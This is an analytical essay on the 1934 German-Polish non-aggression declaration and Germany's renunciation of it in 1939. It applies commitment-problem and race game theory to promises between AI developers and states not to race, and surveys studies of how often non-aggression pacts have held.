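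Poland's conduct towards Czechoslovakia is much harder to defend. At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany should take the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's mostly German-speaking borderland. Poland used the crisis to issue its own ultimatum demanding Trans-Olza, an industrial district with a large Polish population, and its troops marched in on 2 October. Rak's defence of Piłsudski does not cover this, because Piłsudski had died more than three years earlier and the ultimatum was plainly an attempt to revise a border.

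Poland's part in dismembering Czechoslovakia was also a strategic mistake. In 1936 René Massigli, a senior French diplomat, had warned that Germany could encircle Poland from the south if Czechoslovakia had to face Germany alone. Poland could not have saved Czechoslovakia by itself after Britain and France had given way. But by joining in, it gained a small district, weakened a possible partner and confirmed the suspicion in Paris and London that it was working with Hitler.

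### Whether the declaration restrained Germany

Germany did not attack Poland for more than five years after the signing. The declaration may have held it back, or Germany may have had no wish to attack before 1939. Its army was too weak at first, Austria and Czechoslovakia came earlier in Hitler's plans, and he hoped to win Poland as a junior partner in a later war with the Soviet Union. Kornat considers this hope decisive and argues that the rapprochement would not have lasted five years without it.

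The peace between Germany and Poland from 1934 to 1938 is not enough to show that the declaration restrained Germany. A record of Hitler or his generals giving up a move against Poland because they had promised not to make it would be strong evidence that it did. So would Germany keeping its promise after its army was ready and Poland had refused to become a partner. The case for restraint would be weaker if German war plans were aimed elsewhere all along, or if the same government broke similar promises as soon as it had something to gain.

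The known evidence mostly favours the second explanation. A June 1937 directive ordered the German armed forces to prepare for war with France and a surprise attack on Czechoslovakia, and treated Poland only as a country that might join Germany's enemies. Hitler publicly promised in May 1935 to respect the Locarno treaties, then broke them ten months later by sending troops into the Rhineland. Germany recognised Austria's full sovereignty in July 1936 and annexed the country in March 1938.

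Hitler met with military leaders on 5 November 1937, the same day that he reassured Lipski about Danzig. According to notes by his adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler told them that the agreements with Poland would hold only as long as German strength remained unshaken, and that Poland might attack East Prussia if Germany suffered setbacks. He was speaking about Polish behaviour, but he plainly did not think that a promise could restrain a state that saw an opportunity.

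The declaration more plausibly restrained Germany in smaller matters. The German press avoided attacking Poland, and Berlin helped settle the Danzig dispute of 1935 when it could have inflamed it. Hitler had wanted calm in Danzig since 1933, so some of this would have happened without the declaration. But many German diplomats and officers were hostile to Poland, and a signed agreement probably made it easier for Hitler to impose the new policy on them.

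The declaration may also have restrained Poland, which had more to lose than Germany did if it collapsed. Piłsudski and Beck turned down the Eastern Pact partly to preserve the declaration, but they so feared letting the Red Army into Poland that they would probably have refused anyway.

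## How Germany abandoned the declaration in 1939

### The demands over Danzig

On 24 October 1938, less than a month after the Munich agreement, Ribbentrop, now the German foreign minister, met Lipski over lunch in Berchtesgaden. *Polish Documents on Foreign Policy* (Borodziej and Dębski 2009) reprints Lipski's note of the conversation in English. According to the note, Ribbentrop proposed a *Gesamtlösung*, a general settlement between the two countries. Danzig would return to Germany, and Poland would allow a German motorway and railway across the Corridor. Both would be extraterritorial, meaning Poland would have no authority over them. Ribbentrop also wanted a joint policy towards the Soviet Union based on the Anti-Comintern Pact. In return, Poland would keep its railway and economic facilities in Danzig, and Germany might guarantee the border and extend the declaration of 1934 by twenty-five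 years.

Germany was asking Poland for concessions in return for something Poland partly had already. Germany had promised not to use force until at least February 1944, whatever happened over Danzig, and the extension would only have lengthened that promise. The border guarantee would have been new, but its value also depended on Germany keeping its word.

Lipski reminded Ribbentrop of Hitler's assurance, less than a year old, that Danzig's status would not change. He warned that he saw no chance of an agreement that returned the city to Germany. In his instructions of 31 October, Beck offered a treaty in which Poland and Germany would take over the League's role in Danzig and together guarantee the self-government of its German population and Polish rights in the port. He wrote that any attempt to incorporate the city into Germany "must inevitably lead to a conflict", and added that Piłsudski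 had treated Danzig as the test of German intentions towards Poland.

Borodziej and Dębski argue that Hitler's essential demands were political. He wanted Poland to join the Anti-Comintern Pact and consult Berlin on its foreign policy, which would have ended Piłsudski's policy of allying with neither neighbour. This helps explain why Berlin showed so little interest in Polish offers of easier transit and a new arrangement for Danzig.

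On 24 November 1938, the German high command passed on an order from Hitler to prepare for a surprise occupation of Danzig. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg later quoted the order in its judgment. Planning the operation did not breach the declaration, which forbade the use of force but did not mention preparations. Carrying it out would have been a breach, even though Danzig was not Polish territory, because Germany would have been settling a dispute with Poland by force.

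Beck did not know about this order when he met Hitler at Berchtesgaden on 5 January 1939. Hitler said that he had always followed the policy of 1934 and that every Polish division facing Russia saved Germany a division of its own. He said that Danzig was German and would have to return sooner or later, but he promised not to present Poland with a fait accompli there. Beck answered that he saw nothing of equal value for Poland in the proposal.

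Three days later Polish leaders decided to refuse the German demands. Yet on 10 January Beck told Polish missions abroad that the talks had shown that Germany still intended to be a good neighbour. He may have believed that Hitler was still open to a compromise, or wanted to keep the quarrel quiet.

German leaders continued to praise relations with Poland in public. Ribbentrop visited Warsaw at the end of January and spoke of "full confidence in the solid basis of their mutual relations." On 30 January Hitler told the Reichstag that true friends of peace could hardly disagree about the value of the agreement with Poland. A British prosecutor later read this passage to the International Military Tribunal (1945).

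On 15 March Germany occupied Bohemia and Moravia, the Czech part of what remained of Czechoslovakia, and took Slovakia under its protection. German troops could now threaten Poland from the south as well. Six days later Ribbentrop repeated his demands to Lipski. Lipski's report, reprinted by the Polish Ministry of Information (1944), begins with Ribbentrop's complaints about the Polish press and student demonstrations in Warsaw. Ribbentrop would keep the German offer open only if there was a quick settlement.

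Germany seized the port of Memel from Lithuania on 23 March, and Poland mobilised part of its army the same day. On 26 March Poland put its counter-proposals in writing. It offered a joint guarantee of Danzig and the easiest possible transit for Germans across the Corridor, but it would not give up sovereignty over the transit routes. Two days later Beck told Moltke that Poland would treat a German attempt to change Danzig's status by force as a cause of war.

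### The British guarantee and the order to prepare an attack

On 31 March the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the British government would at once give Poland "all support in their power" if any action clearly threatened Polish independence and the Polish government considered it vital to resist with its national forces. France took the same position. The statement, later reprinted in the British Foreign Office's Blue Book, left it largely to Poland to decide when the promise applied. It covered Polish independence but did not mention the border or Danzig.

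Rumours of a German move against Danzig prompted the guarantee. Prazmowska, in *Poland, the 'Danzig Question' and the Outbreak of the Second World War*, describes it as a startling break with Britain's habit of avoiding legal commitments in Europe and as a political gesture meant to warn Germany off. Britain had no way of getting an army to Poland, so the guarantee had to be mostly a warning. On 6 April, during Beck's visit to London, the two governments brought it close to an alliance by announcing that Poland would help Britain on the same terms and that a permanent treaty would follow.

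On 3 April, the German high command issued a revised directive containing Hitler's instructions for *Fall Weiss* ("Case White"), the invasion of Poland. The armed forces were to be ready to attack at any time from 1 September. On 11 April, Hitler signed a further directive. One annex instructed commanders to avoid quarrels with Poland, but added that if Poland became threatening, a "final settlement" would be necessary "notwithstanding the pact with Poland". The planners knew the declaration was still in force but did not treat it as an obstacle. They also aimed to confine the war to Poland, which they thought possible because France's internal troubles would lead Britain to show restraint.

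The attack order came three days after the guarantee, and there is some evidence that the guarantee provoked it. On 25 March Hitler had told the army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, that he didn't want to settle the Danzig question by force because this would push Poland towards Britain. The guarantee removed that reason for caution. But in the same conversation Hitler also said that, if conditions became especially favourable, Germany should crush Poland so completely that it would not matter politically for decades. The guarantee probably brought the decision forward, but the dispute and Hitler's willingness to use force predated it.

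### The German memorandum and the Polish reply

Hitler announced the end of the declaration in a speech to the Reichstag on 28 April, and his government delivered a memorandum to Poland the same day. He told the Reichstag that Germany had not called up a single man and that the international press had invented the claim that Germany intended to attack. The German high command had issued the order for *Fall Weiss*, the plan to attack Poland, on 3 April. A British prosecutor at Nuremberg said that Hitler probably had a copy of the order in his pocket during the speech (transcript published by PHDN).

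In its memorandum, which WW2DB reproduces together with the Polish reply of 5 May, the German government claimed that Poland had "arbitrarily and unilaterally rendered this declaration null and void" by accepting obligations to Britain. This was an attempt to get around the lack of any exit clause for the first ten years, since Germany would not need permission to leave an agreement that Poland had already destroyed.

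Germany's most serious charge was that Poland's agreement with Britain struck "a direct and open blow" against the promise not to use force, because it might require Poland to join a war against Germany that had nothing to do with Polish interests. The Polish government replied that it would have to help Britain only if Germany threatened British independence, and that by then Germany's breach of the Kellogg–Briand Pact would already have freed Poland from the declaration.

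Even without that argument, the text of the declaration does not support Germany's charge. The two governments had promised not to use force to settle disputes between themselves. A promise to help Britain in a future war is not a use of force, and in April 1939 Poland had used none. At most, Germany could have said that Poland might one day break the declaration if Germany attacked Britain, which Germany could choose not to do.

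Germany also complained that Poland had abandoned direct negotiation. It said the declaration was meant to settle differences between Berlin and Warsaw "to the exclusion of external influences", yet Poland preferred a third country's promise of help to Germany's assurance of peace. The Polish government answered that it had made written proposals on 26 March, received no formal reply for a month, and then learned from Hitler's speech that Germany regarded a counter-proposal as a refusal to talk. It wrote that negotiations in which one side had to accept the other's demands unaltered were not negotiations in the spirit of 1934. The declaration's text supports Poland here too, since no clause excluded outside support.

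Germany had a better point when it argued that the clause protecting existing commitments covered Poland's French alliance but not its new agreement with Britain. In its reply, Poland treated the two as equivalent because both were defensive, which did not fully answer the objection. But the declaration did not forbid new alliances. The negotiators could have modeled such a ban on the third article of Poland's 1932 pact with the Soviet Union, in which each country promised not to join any agreement openly hostile to the other "from the point of view of aggression." Even that article would hardly have covered a defensive agreement.

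Germany's own conduct also undercut its reading of the declaration, since a ban on new commitments to other countries would have applied to Germany as well as Poland. The Polish government pointed out that Germany had taken on obligations to Italy and, in March 1939, to Slovakia. The Slovak agreement provided for German garrisons and fortifications in western Slovakia, which Poland considered directed mainly against itself.

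The memorandum was more accurate about the politics. Germany said, correctly, that Poland's agreement with Britain was aimed exclusively at Germany. When Britain and Poland signed their permanent treaty on 25 August, they added a secret protocol identifying Germany as the "European Power" against which they promised to help each other. Germany and Poland no longer had the trust they had professed in 1934, but the declaration did not require it, and a promise not to use force is most useful between governments that distrust each other.

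The order of events also weakens Germany's justification. Ribbentrop presented his demands more than five months before the British guarantee, and Hitler ordered preparations to seize Danzig more than four months before it. Poland turned to Britain in response to German pressure and the occupation of Prague. Germany had already ordered its armed forces to prepare an invasion when it cited that turn as its reason for ending its promise. But Polish Freedom's *Speech made by Józef Beck, the Polish Minister of Foreign Affairs*, an introduction to his address of 5 May, goes too far in the other direction. It treats the German offers as worthless because plans for an attack were already advanced when Germany made them. Such plans existed by April 1939, when Hitler described the offers in public, but no known order to invade Poland dates from October 1938, when Germany first made them.

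According to the Polish reply, Poland had intended to explain to the German envoy in Warsaw why the British agreement was compatible with the declaration, but Germany refused to hear the explanation before acting. Both governments nevertheless ended by saying they were open to a new treaty. Germany said that any such treaty must contain "a clear obligation binding on both parties", even though it was abandoning an obligation of that kind.

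Beck answered Hitler in the Polish parliament on 5 May. He said talks were possible if Germany had peaceful intentions and used peaceful methods. *Beck's Terms*, a New Zealand Herald report on Papers Past, quotes his best-known line, that honour is the only thing without price for men, nations and states.

### Why Germany still wanted an excuse

On 23 May Hitler told his senior commanders that Germany would attack Poland "at the first suitable opportunity." According to his adjutant's record, he said that the reason was Germany's need for more living space and secure food supplies, not Danzig, and that the task was to isolate Poland. He spoke to them again on 22 August, the day before Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union. According to notes of this speech, he promised to supply a propaganda reason for starting the war, "never mind whether it be plausible or not," and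 said that nobody would ask the victor afterwards whether he had told the truth. He said his only fear was that someone would propose mediation at the last moment.

Hitler's excuses make more sense as a message to other governments, above all Britain and France, since a man who spoke like this did not think he needed a legal right to attack. If those governments believed that Poland had broken its word and refused a fair offer, they might find a reason not to fight. On the day he ended the declaration, Hitler also ended the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, which had limited the German fleet. The memorandum to Britain, reproduced as WW2DB's *No. 22* (1939), closes like the one to Poland, with Germany claiming that it acted against its will and would gladly negotiate a clearer agreement.

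Germany's behaviour in the last week of August supports this explanation. Hitler had set the invasion for 26 August, then postponed it after Britain signed its treaty with Poland and Mussolini declined to join the war. He used the delay to try to keep Britain out of the war, offering it a comprehensive agreement once the Polish question was settled. On 29 August he said that he would negotiate if a Polish representative with full powers reached Berlin by midnight the next day. The Austrian chancellor and the Czech president had gone to see Hitler and given in to threats, and the Poles decided not to send anyone. At midnight on 30 August Ribbentrop read the German terms to the British ambassador very fast, refused to give him a copy and said it was too late. The International Military Tribunal concluded that Germany held these talks only to keep Britain and France from honouring their obligations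 to Poland.

There were probably other reasons too. Ending the declaration in April put pressure on Poland to give in, and Hitler may still have hoped it would. He also had to persuade Germans that the war was somebody else's fault. On the night of 31 August, SS men posing as Poles attacked a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border. The invasion began early the next morning, and Hitler told the Reichstag that German troops were returning fire.

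The one disadvantage for Germany of ending the declaration openly was that it gave Poland four months' warning. The warning mattered little because Germany's demands had already alarmed the Poles, and four months was too short for Poland to close the gap in strength.

### What the breach cost Germany

Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September, Britain because of its guarantee to Poland and the treaty of 25 August, and France because of its alliance with Poland and its assurances of that spring. The 1934 declaration obliged neither of them to act. Without their separate commitments, Poland would have had a good legal complaint about Germany's breach of the declaration, but no one would have been obliged to help.

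Britain and France cited the broken treaties to justify going to war. They notified the League of Nations that Germany had violated its obligations to Poland and to the other members of the Kellogg–Briand Pact. The pact did not oblige anyone to punish Germany, and Britain and France had also renounced war in it. But under its preamble, Germany had forfeited the right to complain that they were breaking it.

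Germany had also faced consequences for breaking an earlier promise. No one went to war when it occupied Prague in March 1939, in breach of the Munich agreement. But the foreword to *The French Yellow Book*, France's official collection of documents on the war, describes the occupation as having "irrevocably destroyed the element of mutual confidence" on which a recent Franco-German declaration depended. Britain's guarantee to Poland followed sixteen days later. The loss of trust did not reverse the occupation, but it made Germany's next move far riskier because other governments now committed themselves in advance.

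Even that commitment did not deter Hitler. On 22 August he thought Britain and France were unlikely to fight for Poland, and he accepted the risk that they might. The commitment did not save Poland either. French troops advanced a few miles into the Saarland and then stopped, Britain sent no army, and the last large Polish force surrendered on 6 October. The allies eventually made Germany suffer for breaking its promise to Poland, but much too late to protect the country.

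### The declaration at Nuremberg

The Nuremberg indictment accused the defendants of waging wars of aggression that also violated treaties, and an appendix listed each treaty separately. Charge XV, in the text published by PHDN, alleged that Germany had violated the declaration by using military force against Poland on or about 1 September 1939 to decide a dispute. Another charge alleged that Germany had violated the 1925 arbitration treaty by invading without first trying to settle the dispute peacefully.

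The court spent little time on the declaration. When the British prosecutor Mervyn Griffith-Jones began to read it aloud on 5 December 1945, the presiding judge asked whether he needed to, because the court was already taking judicial notice of the text (accepting it without further proof). Griffith-Jones skipped to the final paragraph, which covered the ten-year term and six months' notice. He said he wanted the judges to have it in mind "in view of what is later alleged by the Nazi Government".

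In 1946 the International Military Tribunal found that the attack on Poland was "most plainly an aggressive war" and that Germany had violated the Kellogg–Briand Pact in every aggressive war charged in the indictment. In discussing broken treaties, the tribunal gave the declaration one sentence, noting that Germany and Poland had explicitly based it on that pact and had outlawed force for ten years. The judges found it unnecessary to consider the remaining treaties, because the court's charter made it a crime to wage either a war of aggression or a war in violation of treaties, and they had already found aggression.

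As a result, the judges never ruled on Germany's claim that Poland had voided the declaration by turning to Britain. They did reject the related defence that other governments, by tolerating Germany's earlier moves, had led the defendants to believe their conduct was lawful. The judges answered that no one could still hold that view after the British and French assurances of March 1939. They sentenced Ribbentrop to death and Neurath, who had signed the declaration for Germany, to fifteen years in prison, though both convictions rested on far more than the attack on Poland.

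## Why a promise between rivals weakens when one grows faster

Germany's promise had the same wording in April 1939 as in January 1934, but Germany had become much stronger and could gain far more by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a promise, but they know from the start that one of them will later have reason to break it.

### The commitment problem

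The idea comes from a puzzle about war. Fighting is so wasteful that two governments should both do better by dividing what they want in rough proportion to their strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was that they hide or exaggerate their strength and so misjudge each other. Another was that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain both would accept.

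A two-year example shows how the second problem can lead to war. States A and B both claim a province that yields an income of 100 a year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the income from then on. A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first year, but B is growing so fast that A's chance will fall to 20 per cent by the second.

If A attacks in the first year, it can expect 150 over the two years (80 per cent of 200, less 10), and B can expect 30. Both would do better under a deal that gave A 80 and B 20 each year, for totals of 160 and 40.

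But B would have no reason to keep the deal in the second year. By then it could expect 70 from a war, much more than the 20 it was promised. A could expect only 10 from a war, so B could cut A's share to 10 without provoking one. A can foresee this. Even if B gave A all of the first year's income, A would end up with 110, so A does better to attack at once.

B may be sincere when it offers the deal. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that a rising state would like to guarantee its future restraint and its rival would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

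The outcome depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If A's chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, A could expect 50 from a war in the second year, so B would have to leave A at least that much. Together with the first year's 100, this would match the 150 that A expects from attacking at once. With any smaller shift, the two states could keep the peace even if A did not trust B at all. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) writes more generally that after a large and rapid enough shift, the formerly weak side "is certain to want to renege."

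Powell argues that the same mechanism explains surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first, and conflicts over things that confer power. One of his examples of the second kind is Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. The Sudetenland contained most of the country's border fortifications, so when Czechoslovakia gave it up, it also lost much of its ability to resist the next demand.

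*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that the theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, war ends the dispute because the winner keeps the province for good. In reality, a defeated country can recover, as Germany did after 1918, and the winner then has to decide again whether to trust it.

### The rising party's signature in 1934

In 1933 Poland and France were roughly in A's position and Germany in B's. The theory predicts a preventive war, but none came, mainly because A was two countries and France did not want to fight. Without France, Poland's chances were much worse. If A's chance of winning in the first year is 50 per cent instead of 80, war is worth only 90 to it, and A may do better with a peace that it knows will not last. Piłsudski seems to have seen the declaration this way, since he expected it to last no more than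 four years.

The declaration imposed the same duty on both countries, but in 1934 Poland gave up an attack that it might still have made with French help, while Germany was too weak to attack anyway. The promise began to constrain Germany only after years of rearmament, when Poland could no longer do much to enforce it. While Germany rearmed, the declaration made an attack on it slightly less likely, although French reluctance to fight probably protected Germany more.

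A promise that requires no sacrifice to make is weak evidence of what its maker will do. Fearon shows this for a government announcing which interests it would fight for. If its rival adjusted its demands to the announcement, the government would announce whatever brought the smallest demand, true or not. The rival therefore learns nothing and makes the same demand it would have made without the announcement. Fearon allows exceptions, such as announcements that require a sacrifice and governments that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. The same reasoning applies to promises of peace. Hitler's assurances about Danzig were useful to him whether or not he meant to keep them, so Poland could not learn his intentions from them.

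*Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states. It argues that there is a significant risk that one state will attack another to stop it from being the first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A company can't start a war, so the nearest thing it can do is race while it still has a chance of keeping up.

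### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Unlike in the two-year example, each developer can decide again every month whether to keep its promise. This can make the promise more likely to last, because if one developer breaks it, its rival may stop holding back in all later months.

Suppose two developers promise each other not to race. Each month, a developer gets R if both keep the promise and P if both race. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets less than P, where T > R > P. A single month is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

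Let d be the factor by which a month's delay multiplies value. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next month is worth 0.9 today. Suppose that a breach goes unnoticed for k months, and that the other developer then races for good. The two choices are worth:

- Keeping the promise: R + Rd + Rd² + … = R/(1 − d)
- Breaking it: T for k months and P afterwards, or [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d)

Restraint pays if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − (T − P)·d^k, which rearranges to:

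d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a developer gains each month from an unnoticed breach, and the bottom is what it loses each month once its rival responds. A longer lag makes d^k smaller and the condition harder to meet.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, a six-month lag is tolerable but a seven-month lag is not, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48. Keeping the promise is worth 30 in total, while breaking it is worth 28.7 with a six-month lag and 30.9 with a seven-month lag.

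If events move three times as fast, a month contains as much change as three months did before, so d falls to 0.9³, or 0.729. The longest tolerable lag is then two months, since 0.729² is about 0.53 and 0.729³ is about 0.39. A system that takes four months to detect a breach would have been good enough before but no longer is, even though neither developer has become less honest or more hostile.

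Changing the payoffs has effects just as large:

| Case | T | R | P | d | Fraction | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 months |
| Events three times as fast | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.50 | 2 months |
| A secret lead is worth more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 2 months |
| Mutual racing is much worse | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 13 months |
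| Racing costs the stronger side nothing | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.00 | none |

In the last case, one party has grown much faster than the other. Its P has risen to equal R, so it loses nothing when its rival starts to race. If P rises above R, even instant detection does not help. Germany was in this position towards Poland in 1939. It renounced the declaration openly, so Poland had no trouble detecting the breach, but Poland could not make the breach unprofitable by itself. The British and French commitments, which were meant to lower P for Germany, did not deter Hitler.

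The formula also assumes that the contest has no known last month. If a developer knew which month was the last, it would race then, because it could not be punished later. Its rival would expect this and race a month earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the promise would fail from the start. If the end is uncertain, the promise can survive, but d is lower. With a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody wins for good, which ends all later payoffs, d falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the tolerable lag falls from six months to three.

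*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes growth in a fuller model of a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same. But their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the longer the follower waited before secretly breaking the pause, the less time it would then need to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it started after a year of the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two.

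The leader therefore has less and less time to respond, and both countries have to pay for closer monitoring to deter a breach. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If computing power doubled every three months, this would happen after about 11 months. In Powell's theory, a visible shift in power undermines the promise, whereas in Gan's model neither country's AI improves during the pause, and the danger comes from how quickly either could improve it.

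In the model, an agreement is even harder to sustain between closely matched rivals. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the same monitoring cost the two countries cannot sustain an agreement even at the start. This matters for frontier developers because several of them have models of similar capability.

A threat to respond to a breach by racing must also be believable. In one version of the model, Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80 per cent. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat deters nobody. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

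### When each side would rather hold back

If racing is dangerous enough, a developer may prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. R is then larger than T, and the contest is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Suppose a developer gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Neither developer then has a reason to break a promise it expects the other to keep, even if a breach would go unnoticed for a long time.

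Mutual racing can still happen, because a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better when q is above one half.

In such a game, a bare pledge can help two developers that both want to hold back, because it gives each a reason to expect restraint from the other. But the pledge does not prove that either will hold back. A developer that had decided to race would make the same pledge, since it would get 2 instead of 1 if its rival held back.

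In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) quotes the exchange before modelling two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. In the model, each firm continues whatever the other does when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

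The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on LessWrong in 2026, estimates when the race becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Let W be the value of winning and D the harm of a catastrophe that destroys both sides. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A side that builds it alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the chance of catastrophe. This is less than 0 when p is greater than W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

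According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. But the result depends on what the decision-makers want. One reader replied that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent for a pause to be preferable. The essay also concedes that verification and assurance remain the hard part, even when both sides would prefer to pause.

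*Racing to Ruin* examines what happens when that assurance is missing. A firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. In a numerical example, if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though both would have stopped if they could watch each other directly.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, every outcome is a race to disaster. If they have somewhat more, they may either stop at once or race forever. In the second case, faster detection can do harm at first, because a firm loses less by racing until it sees the other stop, and if both firms do this, neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first and counting on its rival to follow only when detection becomes faster still.

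### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, having more information can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

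In the model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losing teams get 1 minus their "enmity", so losing is as bad as a disaster for a team with an enmity of 1, while a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. The possible gap between the teams' capabilities also varies, and when it is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

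Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

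In both cases, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can calculate how many precautions it can take without losing. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

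The second row shows an exception, in which making every team's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own, because enmity is low and skill matters little. More competitors usually increase the risk. With enmity at 1 and capability from 0 to 2, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 0 per cent with two teams and 60 per cent with five.

In the model, the information that raises the risk is how close a rival is, so the result does not show that developers should hide from each other whether they are keeping a promise. The teams race only once and have promised each other nothing, so they have no breach to detect and no later chance to respond. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need for an agreement. But in practice, an inspector who checks whether a developer is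 holding back may also reveal how far it has got.

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

Modellers chose most of the payoffs in these models rather than measuring them, so the models cannot establish whether real developers would keep a promise. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions lead to which result.

The most important assumption concerns whether the parties count a shared disaster as their own loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out disaster, so a state that pauses alone always loses. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, also treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, but treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

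Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include disaster and find that the level of risk changes the game. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. The results depend on a measure of the risk from racing:

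- Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a slow pace together, however well they can observe each other.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. If they can hide new models from each other for a while, restraint survives only when that lag is short enough.
- Above 1, they can sustain the slower pace with a lag of any length.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that keeps to the pace of that research gives up less growth. The repeated-promise formula gives a similar result for the middle range, where secretly breaking the promise is tempting but the race that follows is damaging.

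The value of a temporary lead matters too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement by how much the first side to defect improves its chance of winning. A secret breach might improve it very little. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks a three-year pause on the first day and overtakes the leader, which waits the full three years. The leader still reaches the final level of capability first, less than four months after it restarts. The breach helps the follower only if it can do something decisive while it is ahead.

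Most of these models have only two rivals, but the number of rivals also affects the result. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, which penalise a firm for breaking its word or prevent it from doing so, can improve the outcome in some of these markets.

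## How often non-aggression pacts have held

Germany's breach in 1939 is the most notorious failure of a non-aggression pact, but one failure is little evidence of how such pacts usually turn out. Political scientists have collected pacts from many countries and checked whether the signatories later fought each other. Their results conflict, partly because they disagree about which treaties to count.

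### The statistical studies

*Contracting for Peace* (2010), by Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme, is the most direct study of the question. It examined 75 twentieth-century pacts, considering only states that were in a position to fight each other, and found that a pact made military conflict less likely. Lanoszka's *Non-aggression pacts* (2025), a critical review of this research, notes that the effect weakened over time. Mattes and Vonnahme attribute the effect to audience costs, the harm a government suffers for breaking a public promise. Other governments become less willing to make agreements with it, and its own supporters may feel that it has damaged the nation's honour.

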